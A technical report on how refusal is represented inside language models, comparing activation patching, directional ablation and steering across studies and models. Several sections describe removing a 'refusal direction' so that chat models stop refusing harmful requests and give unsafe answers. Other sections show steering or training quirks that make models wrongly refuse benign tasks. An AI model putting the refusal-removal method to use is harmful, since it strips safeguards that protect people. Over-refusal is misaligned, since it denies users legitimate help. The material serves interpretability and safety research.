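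The question mark is more informative because it appears in both prompts. Its state can favour refusal only if the model has already moved information there from "bomb". Patching it had almost no effect in shallow layers but the strongest effect of all in intermediate ones. The effect weakened over the following positions and partly returned at the last one. Hu and colleagues found the same peak just after the harmful word across 40 prompt pairs, and the layers that mattered were deeper for positions nearer the end of the prompt.

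They conclude that the last position holds only a weakened refusal signal. Their metric may partly explain this result. A late patch at the last position mostly determines the first token of the answer. The model predicts the following tokens at new positions, which can still attend to all the unpatched states of the cake prompt. Some patched runs, for example, began with "I'm" and continued with "happy". A patch at the question mark has a longer-lasting effect because the last position and every generated token can attend to the changed state. If the metric measured only the first token, patching the final state at the last position would give a perfect score by construction.

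*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) locates the refusal decision at the last position before the reply, where the states have only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. Moral content was readable at earlier positions but not at this one. The two accounts are compatible if the model works out that a request is harmful in the middle of the prompt and then uses this at the last position to decide whether to refuse.

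The choice of prompts can also affect patching results. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrongful refusals of legitimate tasks, such as translating a sentence about making chlorine gas. A probe could tell these over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly from the earliest layers. But the prompts came from different datasets and differed in wording, so Maskey and colleagues did not trust the probe and turned to patching. Their circuit analysis suggests that refusals depend on many late attention heads, which vary with the task. Translation pairs could therefore identify different heads than direct requests would.

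### Swapping only the component along a direction

Patching a whole state replaces more than a single direction. If we overwrite a late state of the bomb prompt with one from the cake prompt, the model may stop refusing because it has started on a cake recipe. A perfect score from such a patch is therefore weak evidence for any particular direction. Nadaf reports that patching the residual stream recovered the full effect at some layers for tasks on which steering worked well, and none of it for the hardest tasks. This shows where the task information passes, but the swapped states contain much more than the steering vector.

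To test a refusal direction, we swap only the component along it:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{harmful}} + \big(\hat{r} \cdot x_{\text{harmless}} - \hat{r} \cdot x_{\text{harmful}}\big)\, \hat{r}.$$

If the component is 7 in the harmful run and −2 in the harmless run, we subtract 9 times the unit direction from the harmful run's state. This changes the component to −2 and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged, including most of what the state represents about bombs.

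Activation patching is the closest of the three interventions to a test of mediation, which concerns the values a component takes when nobody intervenes. It inserts a value that the model produced on a similar prompt. Setting the component to zero may insert a value that no prompt produces. For example, if the component averages 9 on harmful prompts and 5 on harmless ones, zero lies far outside its usual range. Adding a fixed multiple of the direction can also push the component outside that range.

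Causal mediation analysis has a name for the quantity this swap measures, the indirect effect. Vig and colleagues used the approach in 2020 to study gender bias in language models. Let $Y(p, m)$ be the refusal metric on prompt $p$ when we force the component to the value $m$, and let $M(p)$ be the value it takes by itself. For a harmful prompt $h$ and a harmless prompt $b$,

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(h, M(b)) - Y(h, M(h)), \qquad \text{total effect} = Y(b, M(b)) - Y(h, M(h)).$$

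The normalised score $\Delta$ is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. It was 75% in the earlier example, where the prompts scored 4 and −4 and the swap lowered the harmful prompt's score from 4 to −2.

The opposite swap gives the direct effect, $Y(b, M(h)) - Y(h, M(h))$, which is the change in score when the prompt becomes harmless but the component keeps its value from the harmful prompt. If the harmless prompt then scores 0, the direct effect is −4, or 50% of the total. The two shares add up to 125% because swapping the component moves the harmful prompt's score by 6 points but the harmless prompt's by only 4. Researchers who claim that a direction mediates 75% of refusal should therefore specify which prompt they patched.

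Patching experiments can also measure changes along a refusal direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety. It patches or removes attention heads, measures how the state's component along a shared refusal direction changes, and compares the result with the same interventions on random heads. This helps identify what writes to the direction, but doesn't show how the direction affects the answer.

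### Dormant pathways

The inserted value occurs naturally, but patching combines it with the rest of a state from a harmful prompt, and perhaps no prompt would ever produce that combination. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can make an irrelevant direction look like a mediator.

Their argument involves two directions at right angles, $d$ and $u$. The two prompts differ along $d$, but it is disconnected, meaning that changes along it don't affect later parts of the model. Changes along $u$ would affect later parts, but it is dormant, meaning that it has the same value in both prompts. Swapping the component along either direction therefore doesn't change the output. But the prompts also differ along the direction halfway between the two, because of $d$, so swapping the component along that direction shifts the state. This shift moves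 the state partly along $u$, which changes the output.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. An input $x$ produces three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value is therefore disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in a component from a run on 5. Patching along the third axis changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, although the network doesn't normally use this direction to copy its input.

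Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands some milk to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". To do this, the model uses a signal for which name came first. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP to reverse that signal when patched. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space are disconnected from its output.

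| What they swapped | Fall in the preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same without the part that key later heads ignore | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The MLP direction had a sizeable effect but lost most of it without its disconnected part. Swapping the entire MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The training procedure also found effective directions after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers. The residual-stream direction kept its effect in every comparison. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention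 was most sensitive, against about 0.03 for random vectors.

Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream because it contains the output of every earlier component at a given position, so none of them can bypass the patch there. This is reassuring for work on refusal, which mostly uses residual-stream directions.

The effect of a patch also depends on how we compute the direction. A probe direction can have a component along a dormant direction, while a difference in means has none (apart from sampling noise) because the two classes have the same average there. In the two-dimensional example from the start of the report, refused and answered prompts differed only in the first coordinate, but the probe direction was proportional to (1, −0.8). Swapping along it between two typical prompts shifts the second coordinate by about half the distance between the class averages.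 If later layers use the second coordinate, the patch will have an effect unrelated to how the model normally refuses.

### The reply and some useful checks

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these effects illusions. They argue that a model's states naturally vary along dimensions that later layers ignore, so even a direction the model uses will usually have a disconnected part. Losing some of the effect when that part is removed is therefore weak evidence of an illusion.

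They support this with the copying network. Its third axis carries the signal, but we can split that axis into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the one direction that everyone agrees is sound fails the check.

However, this calculation leaves the connected part at its reduced length of 0.45, whereas the patching formula needs a unit vector. After rescaling to unit length, the output is 5 and the sound direction passes. The illusory direction also passes. The network has a single output, so the connected part of every direction that affects it lies along the same line, (0, 2, 1). The check therefore can't distinguish sound from illusory directions in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has hundreds of connected dimensions.

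Wu and colleagues also question the metric. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. A large fall in the logit difference can leave behaviour unchanged. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently moves the log-odds halfway is important even if it can't flip the answer alone. Both points are reasonable, and they support reporting both the change in logit difference and how often the answer changes.

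A further objection is that Makelov and colleagues, in a second experiment, on factual recall, trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Training on one pair can yield a direction that just produces the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many pairs and testing on new ones. The experiment on names already did this, with new names, places and sentence templates in the test set.

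The two groups agree about the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, the direction they trained in the residual stream had the intended effect on the prediction about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for a direction in the MLP.

When testing a refusal direction, it makes sense to follow both groups' advice and patch in the residual stream, use new prompt pairs, and count changed answers as well as logits. It also helps to replace the whole activation at the same place. If patching the direction has a large effect but replacing the whole activation has none, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation, although two real pathways that normally cancel out would produce the same result. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common.

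### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every activation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so testing every head takes 1,024 runs per prompt pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the score with respect to every activation in the harmful run. The estimate for an activation is

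$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patched}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} \approx (x_{\text{harmless}} - x_{\text{harmful}}) \cdot \nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}.$$

For a single direction, it becomes a product of two numbers:

$$\big(\hat{r} \cdot x_{\text{harmless}} - \hat{r} \cdot x_{\text{harmful}}\big)\,\big(\hat{r} \cdot \nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}\big).$$

The first factor is how much the prompts differ along the direction, and the second is how strongly the score responds to it. These factors show how the dormant-pathway problem arises. Halfway between $d$ and $u$, the first factor comes entirely from $d$ and the second entirely from $u$, so their product isn't zero. But if we apply the formula to $d$ or $u$ separately, one factor is zero, so the product is zero too.

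Gradient estimates of a swap's effect can be wrong because the gradient describes small changes, and a swap between prompts can be large. Suppose a component with value $c$ adds $3\max(0, c - 1)$ to the refusal score, so it has no effect until $c$ exceeds 1. Let $c$ be 5 on the harmful prompt and 0 on the harmless one. In the harmful run the gradient is 3, so the estimated effect of swapping in the harmless value is −15, while the true effect is −12. In the harmless run the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect of swapping in the harmful value is zero, while the true effect is +12.

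Attribution patching estimates can also have the wrong sign. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found this for a number of components, and interpreted the reversals as evidence that training had changed how MLPs interact with refusal in a nonlinear way. At the least, the reversals mean the linear estimate was poor for those components. Attribution patching is best used to choose candidates to test with exact patching.

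### How post-training changes refusal circuits

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* combined the two methods to test whether the way developers train a model to refuse affects which components it uses. The study trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways each. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example answers. Reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT) adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe. ORPO, a form of preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The two SFT versions used 16,000 general prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, but ORPO used a different set of 11,179, so differences between ORPO and the others may partly come from the data.

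The experimenters used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For each pair, they replaced the residual stream in the harmful run with the one from the harmless run, one layer at a time. They chose the five layers with the largest effects and used attribution patching to pick five attention heads. They then ran exact activation patching on those heads and on the five layers' MLPs.

The effects peaked in late layers in all nine models. In Llama with SFT or ORPO, they fell to a minimum at layer 12 and then rose gradually. The paper suggests that early layers detect harm and layers from 16 onwards carry out the refusal. This is plausible, but the curves are weaker evidence for it than they look, because the paper does not specify which position it patched. If it was the last position, the usual choice, the score must reach 1 by the end of the network, since the patch there replaces the state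 that produces the logits. The score would then rise towards the end regardless of which layers determine whether the model refuses.

A steering test in the same study suggests that the layers with the largest patching effects are not always the best place to intervene. In Gemma with Ra-SFT, adding the refusal direction at layers 22 to 26, where it was relatively large, reduced the success rate of adversarial prompts from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it at the layers with the largest patching effects, which were all later, reduced the rate only from 38.0% to 32.8%.

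The results for individual components are more distinctive. To test how stable they were, the experimenters resampled the prompt pairs 1,000 times and correlated each new ranking of components with the original.

| Model | Training | Strongest component | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | head 25, layer 30 | 0.75 |
| | Ra-SFT | MLP, layer 31 | 0.81 |
| | ORPO | MLP, layer 29 | 0.63 |
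| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | MLP, layer 40 | 0.45 |
| | Ra-SFT | MLP, layer 39 | 0.93 |
| | ORPO | MLP, layer 38 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | MLP, layer 32 | 0.79 |
| | Ra-SFT | MLP, layer 31 | 0.90 |
| | ORPO | MLP, layer 32 | 0.87 |

In Llama after SFT, head 25 had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. Swapping in its output from the harmless run made the refusal stronger, with a normalised effect of −0.33. The head's effect was −0.20 after Ra-SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. After Ra-SFT, the MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect, and swapping its output alone closed 90% of the gap between the harmful and harmless runs.

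Gemma had no dominant component after SFT or ORPO. All the tested components had effects between 0.24 and 0.47, which explains why their ranking changed so much when the prompts did. There were at least ten of them, so the effects add up to well over 1 and can't be read as separate shares of the refusal. The same signal may pass through several components in turn, in which case it would be measured again with each swap. The effects were much more uneven after Ra-SFT, with −0.44 for the MLP in layer 39, +0.25 for the MLP in layer 37, and almost none for the heads.

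Qwen relied mainly on MLPs after all three kinds of training. With ORPO, for instance, the MLP in layer 32 had an effect of 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the strongest head. Attribution patching had selected the heads, though, so the exact test would have missed any head with a small gradient but a large true effect.

The Ra-SFT results for Gemma and Qwen need some extra caution because those models write a block of reasoning before every answer. The experimenters removed this block before labelling answers as refusals or compliance. But a logit difference measured at the end of the prompt would compare possible first tokens of the reasoning, so it may be a poor predictor of whether the model refuses.

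## Ablation: does refusal need the direction?

Patching replaces a state's component along a direction with its value from another prompt. Directional ablation removes the component, so it needs no second prompt. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests but otherwise behaves normally, its refusals depended on the direction.

### Zero or the harmless average

For a state $x$ and a unit direction $\hat{r}$, directional ablation computes

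$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}.$$

Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a harmful prompt produces the state (5, 2.5). The dot product is 3 + 2 = 5, so we subtract 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and get (2, −1.5). The component along the direction is now zero, and the part of the state at right angles to it has not changed.

Another version sets the component to its average on prompts the model answers:

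$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r} + (\hat{r} \cdot \mu_{\text{answered}})\,\hat{r}.$$

If answered prompts average (3.2, 0.1), their component is 2, and the two versions give:

| State | Component set to zero | Component set to the harmless average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: (5, 2.5) | (2, −1.5) | (3.2, 0.1) |
| Harmless average: (3.2, 0.1) | (2, −1.5) | (3.2, 0.1) |

Both versions remove the difference between the two states, but setting the component to zero also moves the harmless state, leaving both states in positions that neither prompt would produce.

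Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue for setting the component to its harmless average instead of removing it, which sets it to zero. Zero means "no refusal" only if the model uses it that way, and typical activations often lie far from the origin. Their clearest example is a chat model based on RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries information between positions in a running state instead of using attention. When they removed the refusal direction, the model answered a harmful request with digits and word fragments. When they set the component to the harmless average, it answered in fluent English. They print only one such pair of answers, but they also inspected the activations and found that removal was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2, which would explain the difference.

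The scale in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* makes such differences measurable. If the component is $a_h$ on a harmful prompt and $a_b$ on its harmless partner, setting it to $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - (a_h + a_b)}{a_h - a_b}.$$

A dose of 1 keeps the harmful prompt's own value, −1 replaces it with the harmless value, and 0 puts it halfway between the two. In the example above, the components are 5 and 2, so setting the component to zero is a dose of −2.3, well past the harmless value. If they were 3 and −3, setting it to zero would be a dose of 0, which removes only half of the difference. Ablation can therefore overshoot the harmless value in one model and fall short of it in another, so experimenters should report the average component for each class.

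Comparing zeroing a component with setting it to its average on harmless prompts also helps to detect a component that is necessary for refusal but doesn't mediate it. For example, a component might be 9 on both harmful and harmless prompts, while later layers can write a refusal only if it is above 5. Setting it to zero would stop every refusal, but setting it to its harmless average, also 9, would change nothing.

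Marshall and colleagues tested their version on ten models, changing the state at every position but only at one layer near the middle. When they set the component to the harmless average at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the model still refused harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. The refusal rates nearly matched only when the researchers moved the component further, by half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. This suggests that some of the prompt's influence on refusal bypasses the component at that layer. Marshall and colleagues think the direction may be slightly wrong, or the removal may leave some information behind. More thorough erasure methods did not help in their early experiments and often made the results worse.

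### The founding test in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means directions across layers and closing template tokens, then had to choose one.

They scored the candidates on separate validation prompts. The winner was the direction whose removal gave the lowest refusal metric on harmful prompts, provided it met three conditions:

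| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Adding the direction gives harmless prompts a refusal metric above zero | Directions that can stop refusals but can't cause them |
| Removing it changes the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of less than 0.1 on average | Directions whose removal disturbs ordinary answers |
| It comes from the first 80% of the layers | Directions that merely block refusal words |

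Without the depth condition, the selection procedure could choose a direction from a late layer because ablating it makes "I" or "Sorry" less likely, even though the model might still refuse in other words.

The KL condition limits changes to the first token fairly strictly. Suppose a model normally begins its answer to a harmless prompt with "Here" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. If removing the direction lowers the probability of "Here" to 75%, the divergence is 0.07, which is acceptable. If it lowers the probability to 70%, the divergence is 0.12, which is too high. But the condition doesn't measure later tokens, so a direction could pass even if removing it made the text incoherent after a sentence or two.

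In their main test, Arditi and colleagues removed the chosen direction at every layer and position while the models answered 100 harmful requests from the standard JailbreakBench test set. The models had refused nearly all of these requests without the intervention, but removing the direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models and increased the share of unsafe answers. The researchers also found that an equivalent edit to a model's weights had little effect on its other abilities.

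They then tested the opposite intervention on 100 harmless prompts. They added the difference-in-means vector, without rescaling it, at every token position, including the tokens the model had generated, but only at the layer the vector came from. The models began to refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, a Gemma model warned that yoga was not recommended and could lead to serious health risks, including death.

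That answer would be odd if the direction encoded only "refuse". It seems more like the answer of a model that represents yoga as dangerous. Arditi and colleagues make no claim about what their directions represent, and say they might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. The interventions can't distinguish between these possibilities. If a model refuses a request because it represents the request as dangerous, removing the danger signal stops the refusal and adding it causes one, which are the same effects a pure refusal signal would have.

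The results are strong evidence that, in these models, refusing harmful requests depends on something along the direction, and that adding enough of it makes them refuse. It is less certain that the direction "mediated" refusal in the strict sense of the title's word, because neither intervention sets the component to the value it would take on a matching prompt.

### Removal at one layer and at every layer

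Removing a component at one layer doesn't prevent later layers from writing it again. Arditi and colleagues therefore removed it at every layer, so that the model could never represent the direction and they could attribute the change in behaviour to it. This makes the test less specific, because a direction fitted at layer 15 may carry something unrelated to refusal at layer 3, and the ablation removes that as well.

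They later found that they did not need to remove the direction at every layer. In Qwen-1.8B, which has 24 layers, they removed it from a chosen layer to the end and varied the starting layer. Starting before about layer 14 added little, and starting after about layer 17 had little effect. Removing the direction only at layers 14 to 17 worked roughly as well as removing it at every layer.

This result shows where the model uses the direction much better than a stability heatmap could. Refusal directions fitted at different layers of this model stay similar from about layer 14 onwards, even though the network seems to make little further use of the component by layer 18. The width of the window probably varies, since another experimenter working with Qwen and Qwen2.5 models saw only minimal effects from ablating one to three layers and had to ablate seven or more to match ablation at every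 layer.

A small replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tested whether refusal depends on one layer. The experimenter first removed each layer's own direction at that layer alone, and layer 12 had the largest effect. The experimenter then compared three kinds of removal on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, using a phrase list to detect refusals.

| What the experimenter removed | Answers without refusal phrases | Average refusal score |
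|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, at all 32 layers | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, at all 32 layers | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, at every layer except 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

The experimenter read the flagged answers from the first two conditions and found that they were compliant too. One, for instance, contained the word "cannot" in a sentence about waste disposal.

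Skipping layer 12 in the ablation made no difference, and the experimenter concludes that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. The result supports only the weaker claim that removing the direction at layer 12 is unnecessary when it is also removed at the other 31 layers. Whatever layer 12 writes along the direction stays in the residual stream, and the ablation at the next layer removes most of it if the two layers' directions are similar. A model with a single refusal signal that passes through many layers would therefore give the same result. A better test of redundancy would remove the direction everywhere except in a few separated layers and check whether those layers can restore refusal.

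The scores also differ in a way the percentages don't show. If they use the same log-odds metric as Arditi and colleagues, −3.67 corresponds to a probability of about 2% for the refusal openers and −0.98 to about 27%. Both models comply under greedy decoding, but with random sampling the second might still begin a refusal about a quarter of the time, so we can't yet call the three removals equivalent.

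### When removal changes nothing

A model that normally uses the direction may still refuse after the direction is removed. One reason is self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers in a language model as it recalled facts, and found that another layer then compensated. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the model's current top token. Training with dropout, which disables random parts of a network, could be expected to make the network robust to such losses, but their models had trained without it, so it caused neither effect.

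*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this from whole layers and one set of facts to individual attention heads and general text. Self-repair appeared in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied between heads. Removing a head can therefore change the logits much less than the head's direct effect on them would suggest, and the same could be true of removing a refusal direction.

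Compensation can occur without a backup switching on. Suppose the component directly raises the refusal score by 4 points, and a later neuron that reads the component lowers the score by 3. Removing the component also removes the neuron's effect, so the score falls by 1 point instead of 4.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair usually comes from components that already oppose the ablated ones and oppose them less as their signal weakens. In the main experiment, four chat models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The experimenters changed these neurons by measured amounts and recorded how much each of 81 later neurons and other small components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of the 81, the contribution followed a roughly straight line as the core signal changed. A dormant backup's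 contribution would have stayed flat until the core signal had weakened enough, then risen. Of the 68, 52 opposed the core neurons even in the unmodified model, and their opposition shrank in proportion to the core signal. The other 16 reinforced the core neurons.

The line also predicted responses at doses the experimenters had held back, with an error of about 9% of a component's range. In a second task, where GPT-2 Small completes sentences about two people, seven of the ten attention heads they could test also followed such a line, and all seven opposed the signal. The ratio of 52 to 16 may be unusual, though, because they chose the 81 components whose weights pointed to words for true or false. The experimenters did not test refusal, but the method would carry over, because one could remove a quarter, half and then all of a refusal component and see whether later components respond gradually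 or suddenly.

Removing the direction at every layer stops later layers from rebuilding it, but they can still produce a refusal along another direction. Some refusals may also continue because they never depended on a safety direction.

A less interesting cause of a null result is an inaccurate direction. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by an amount $a$ along the true direction $\hat{r}$, and we remove a direction $\hat{v}$ whose cosine with it is $c$. The difference that remains along $\hat{r}$ is

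$$a\,(1 - c^2).$$

Removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.68 with the model's own refusal direction leaves 54% of the difference, and the cosine has to exceed 0.95 before less than 10% remains. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) had this problem in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* when they transferred refusal directions from two transformers to Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention. Their first method of aligning the activation spaces produced directions with cosines of 0.68 and 0.35 to Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction, and removing them barely affected refusals. When they standardised the activations before the alignment, the cosine rose to 0.998. Removing the transferred directions then raised the share of harmful prompts that got unsafe answers from 10.5% to 44.0% and 45.0%, about the same as the 41.5% from removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction.

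### When damage looks like an effect

Removing a direction can also stop refusals by breaking the model. In one test, Bosco and Srinivasan transferred a direction from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral-7B and removed it there. The judge model scored 92.5% of the answers as successful attacks, but only 3.0% passed a coherence check that looks for repetitive text. The judge had counted broken text as compliance, and Bosco and Srinivasan do not use the result as evidence.

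Their judge for attack success was a version of Llama Guard, the family of classifiers that Arditi and colleagues also used. Evidently, a safety classifier doesn't always label gibberish as safe, so an experiment can mistake gibberish for a successful attack. It is better to check coherence separately and report how many answers are both coherent and compliant. A repetition check will still miss fluent text that ignores the question. Joad and colleagues also measured accuracy and over-refusal, which helps to detect subtler damage.

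Damaging the model can also produce output that looks like refusal. In the Llama-3.1-8B replication, adding 20 times the unit refusal direction made the model repeat the word "prohibited" until the end of every answer. Adding the difference in means without rescaling it produced coherent refusals on 99 of 100 harmless prompts.

Removing random directions shows how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the model. Bosco and Srinivasan did this in several models after transferring Llama-3.1-8B's refusal direction to them. They report the percentage of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer.

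| Model and place of removal | No removal | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

RWKV-6 is a recurrent network, and Zamba2 combines attention with the mechanism used in Falcon-Mamba. The locations in the table are the outputs of single blocks before they are added to the residual stream. In Falcon-Mamba, ablating a random direction had no effect, so the whole increase is specific to the refusal direction. In RWKV-6, ablating a random direction produced more than half of the increase. This control shows that RWKV-6's 54.7% is weaker evidence than Falcon-Mamba's 44.0%, even though it is larger.

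For plain directional ablation, a random direction can be too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a state's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the state's length, so removing it hardly changes the state. If the component along the refusal direction is much larger, removing it changes the state much more, and the two ablations are not comparable. A fairer control moves the state along the random direction by the same distance that ablation moved it along the refusal direction.

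### Directions chosen by their effect

Arditi and colleagues chose the direction whose removal had the largest effect on the validation prompts, so some of that effect was luck. A model with 32 layers and five closing template tokens has about 130 candidates in the first 80% of its depth. If all of them were equally good and each validation score had a standard error of 0.5, the best one would appear about 1.3 points better than it was. In practice the overestimate would be smaller, because neighbouring layers give similar scores. Arditi and colleagues removed this bias by testing the chosen direction on new prompts, the 100 from JailbreakBench.

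The problem grows when the search covers every possible direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) uses gradient descent to find refusal directions, optimising partly for what it calls surgical ablation. Removing the direction should make the model answer harmful prompts it had refused, while its behaviour on harmless prompts stays normal. This is a good standard for any ablation because it rules out most broken models, but passing the test is less informative when the direction was optimised to pass it. A pass shows that such a direction exists, and new prompts can show that the effect generalises. Because a search of this kind can find dormant directions, a separate check, such as patching in the component's natural values, is needed to test whether the model uses the direction in ordinary runs.

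A difference in means is less open to this objection. It is computed only from activations in ordinary runs, and choosing a vector by its effect means choosing from a limited number of these differences.

### Removing several directions at once

If refusal occupies more than one dimension, removing more directions should stop more refusals. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) tested this in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction* with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Elazar and colleagues used to remove grammatical information from BERT. In this test, INLP's classifiers separate harmful from harmless prompts, and its repeated rounds give a set of directions instead of one.

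In five open chat models, they tested two ways of using this set against ordinary ablation of the difference in means. Removing all the INLP directions was consistently weaker than removing the single difference in means. Counterfactual flipping, which pushes each state to the other side of the classifiers' boundaries instead of erasing its position, worked about as well as ordinary ablation.

The number of directions therefore mattered less than where the states ended up. Removal put them between the harmful and harmless clusters, while flipping put them inside the opposite cluster. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that a model may encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. A simpler explanation uses the dose scale. A state between the clusters has received a dose of about 0, and later layers still process it as half harmful, while a flipped state has received about −1,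 the full harmless value. If this is right, setting the INLP components to their harmless averages should work nearly as well as flipping, and a partial flip should give an intermediate result.

They also found that the first few INLP directions gave most of the reduction in refusals while keeping perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, close to normal. The later directions seem to disturb the model more than they help control refusal. This is some evidence that only a few dimensions matter, but it doesn't show that only one does. INLP starts from classifier directions, and the most accurate classifier's direction can be far from the difference in means, so INLP may need several directions to cover what the difference in means covers with one.

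## Steering: is adding the direction enough to produce refusal?

Steering, or activation addition, adds a component to see whether the model starts refusing, whereas ablation removes one to see whether it stops. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream on prompts that the model would normally answer, then counts the refusals. If there are enough of them, the direction is sufficient to cause refusal. Showing this is much easier than showing that the model normally refuses through that direction, and quite a few different directions produce refusals when added.

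### Layer, positions, sign and dose

For a state $x$ and a unit direction $\hat{r}$, steering computes

$$x' = x + \alpha \hat{r}.$$

Most experimenters add the direction at a single layer, because the residual stream carries it forward to later layers. If the layer is very late, the addition may only raise the logit of "I". Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tried every layer of Qwen3-4B and found that additions in the early layers often produced degenerate text, while most of the useful effects came from the middle layers.

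The experimenter can add the vector at every position, including generated tokens, or only in the prompt. Adding it again at each new token makes it hard for the model to return to a normal answer, so adding it only in the prompt is the stricter test. Joad and colleagues compared these options using directions built from sparse autoencoder features, and also tried steering only every second or third generated token. Steering less often required a larger $\alpha$, but the pattern of results hardly changed.

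Adding the direction with a positive $\alpha$ tests whether it is sufficient for refusal, which requires prompts that the model doesn't already refuse. The model that Itai and colleagues studied refused all of their harmful test prompts without steering, so adding the harm direction could increase refusals only on the harmless ones. A negative $\alpha$ resembles ablation, but it subtracts the same amount from every state, regardless of the size of that state's component along the direction.

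The value of $\alpha$ means little by itself, because the states of some models are much longer than those of others. Joad and colleagues used 100 for Gemma-2-9B, 15 for Qwen-7B-Chat and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B, and got similar refusal rates for most directions. A more comparable measure is the dose as a fraction of the state's own length,

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

If the added vector is at right angles to the state, normalisation in the next layer shrinks the original state by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. A dose of $\delta = 0.2$ shrinks it by 2%, a dose of 1 by 29%, and a dose of 3 by 68%. At a dose of 3, the model may behave oddly whatever the direction represents. The length of the state can also vary between positions, so a fixed $\alpha$ can give different doses at different positions.

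### What the controls rule out

Adding a large enough vector in any direction can change a model's answer, so the basic control is to add random directions of equal length. Itai and colleagues found no systematic effect from such directions, although they ran this control only once. But in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe could detect errors that propagate through a model's written reasoning, yet adding its direction changed error rates no more than adding random directions did.

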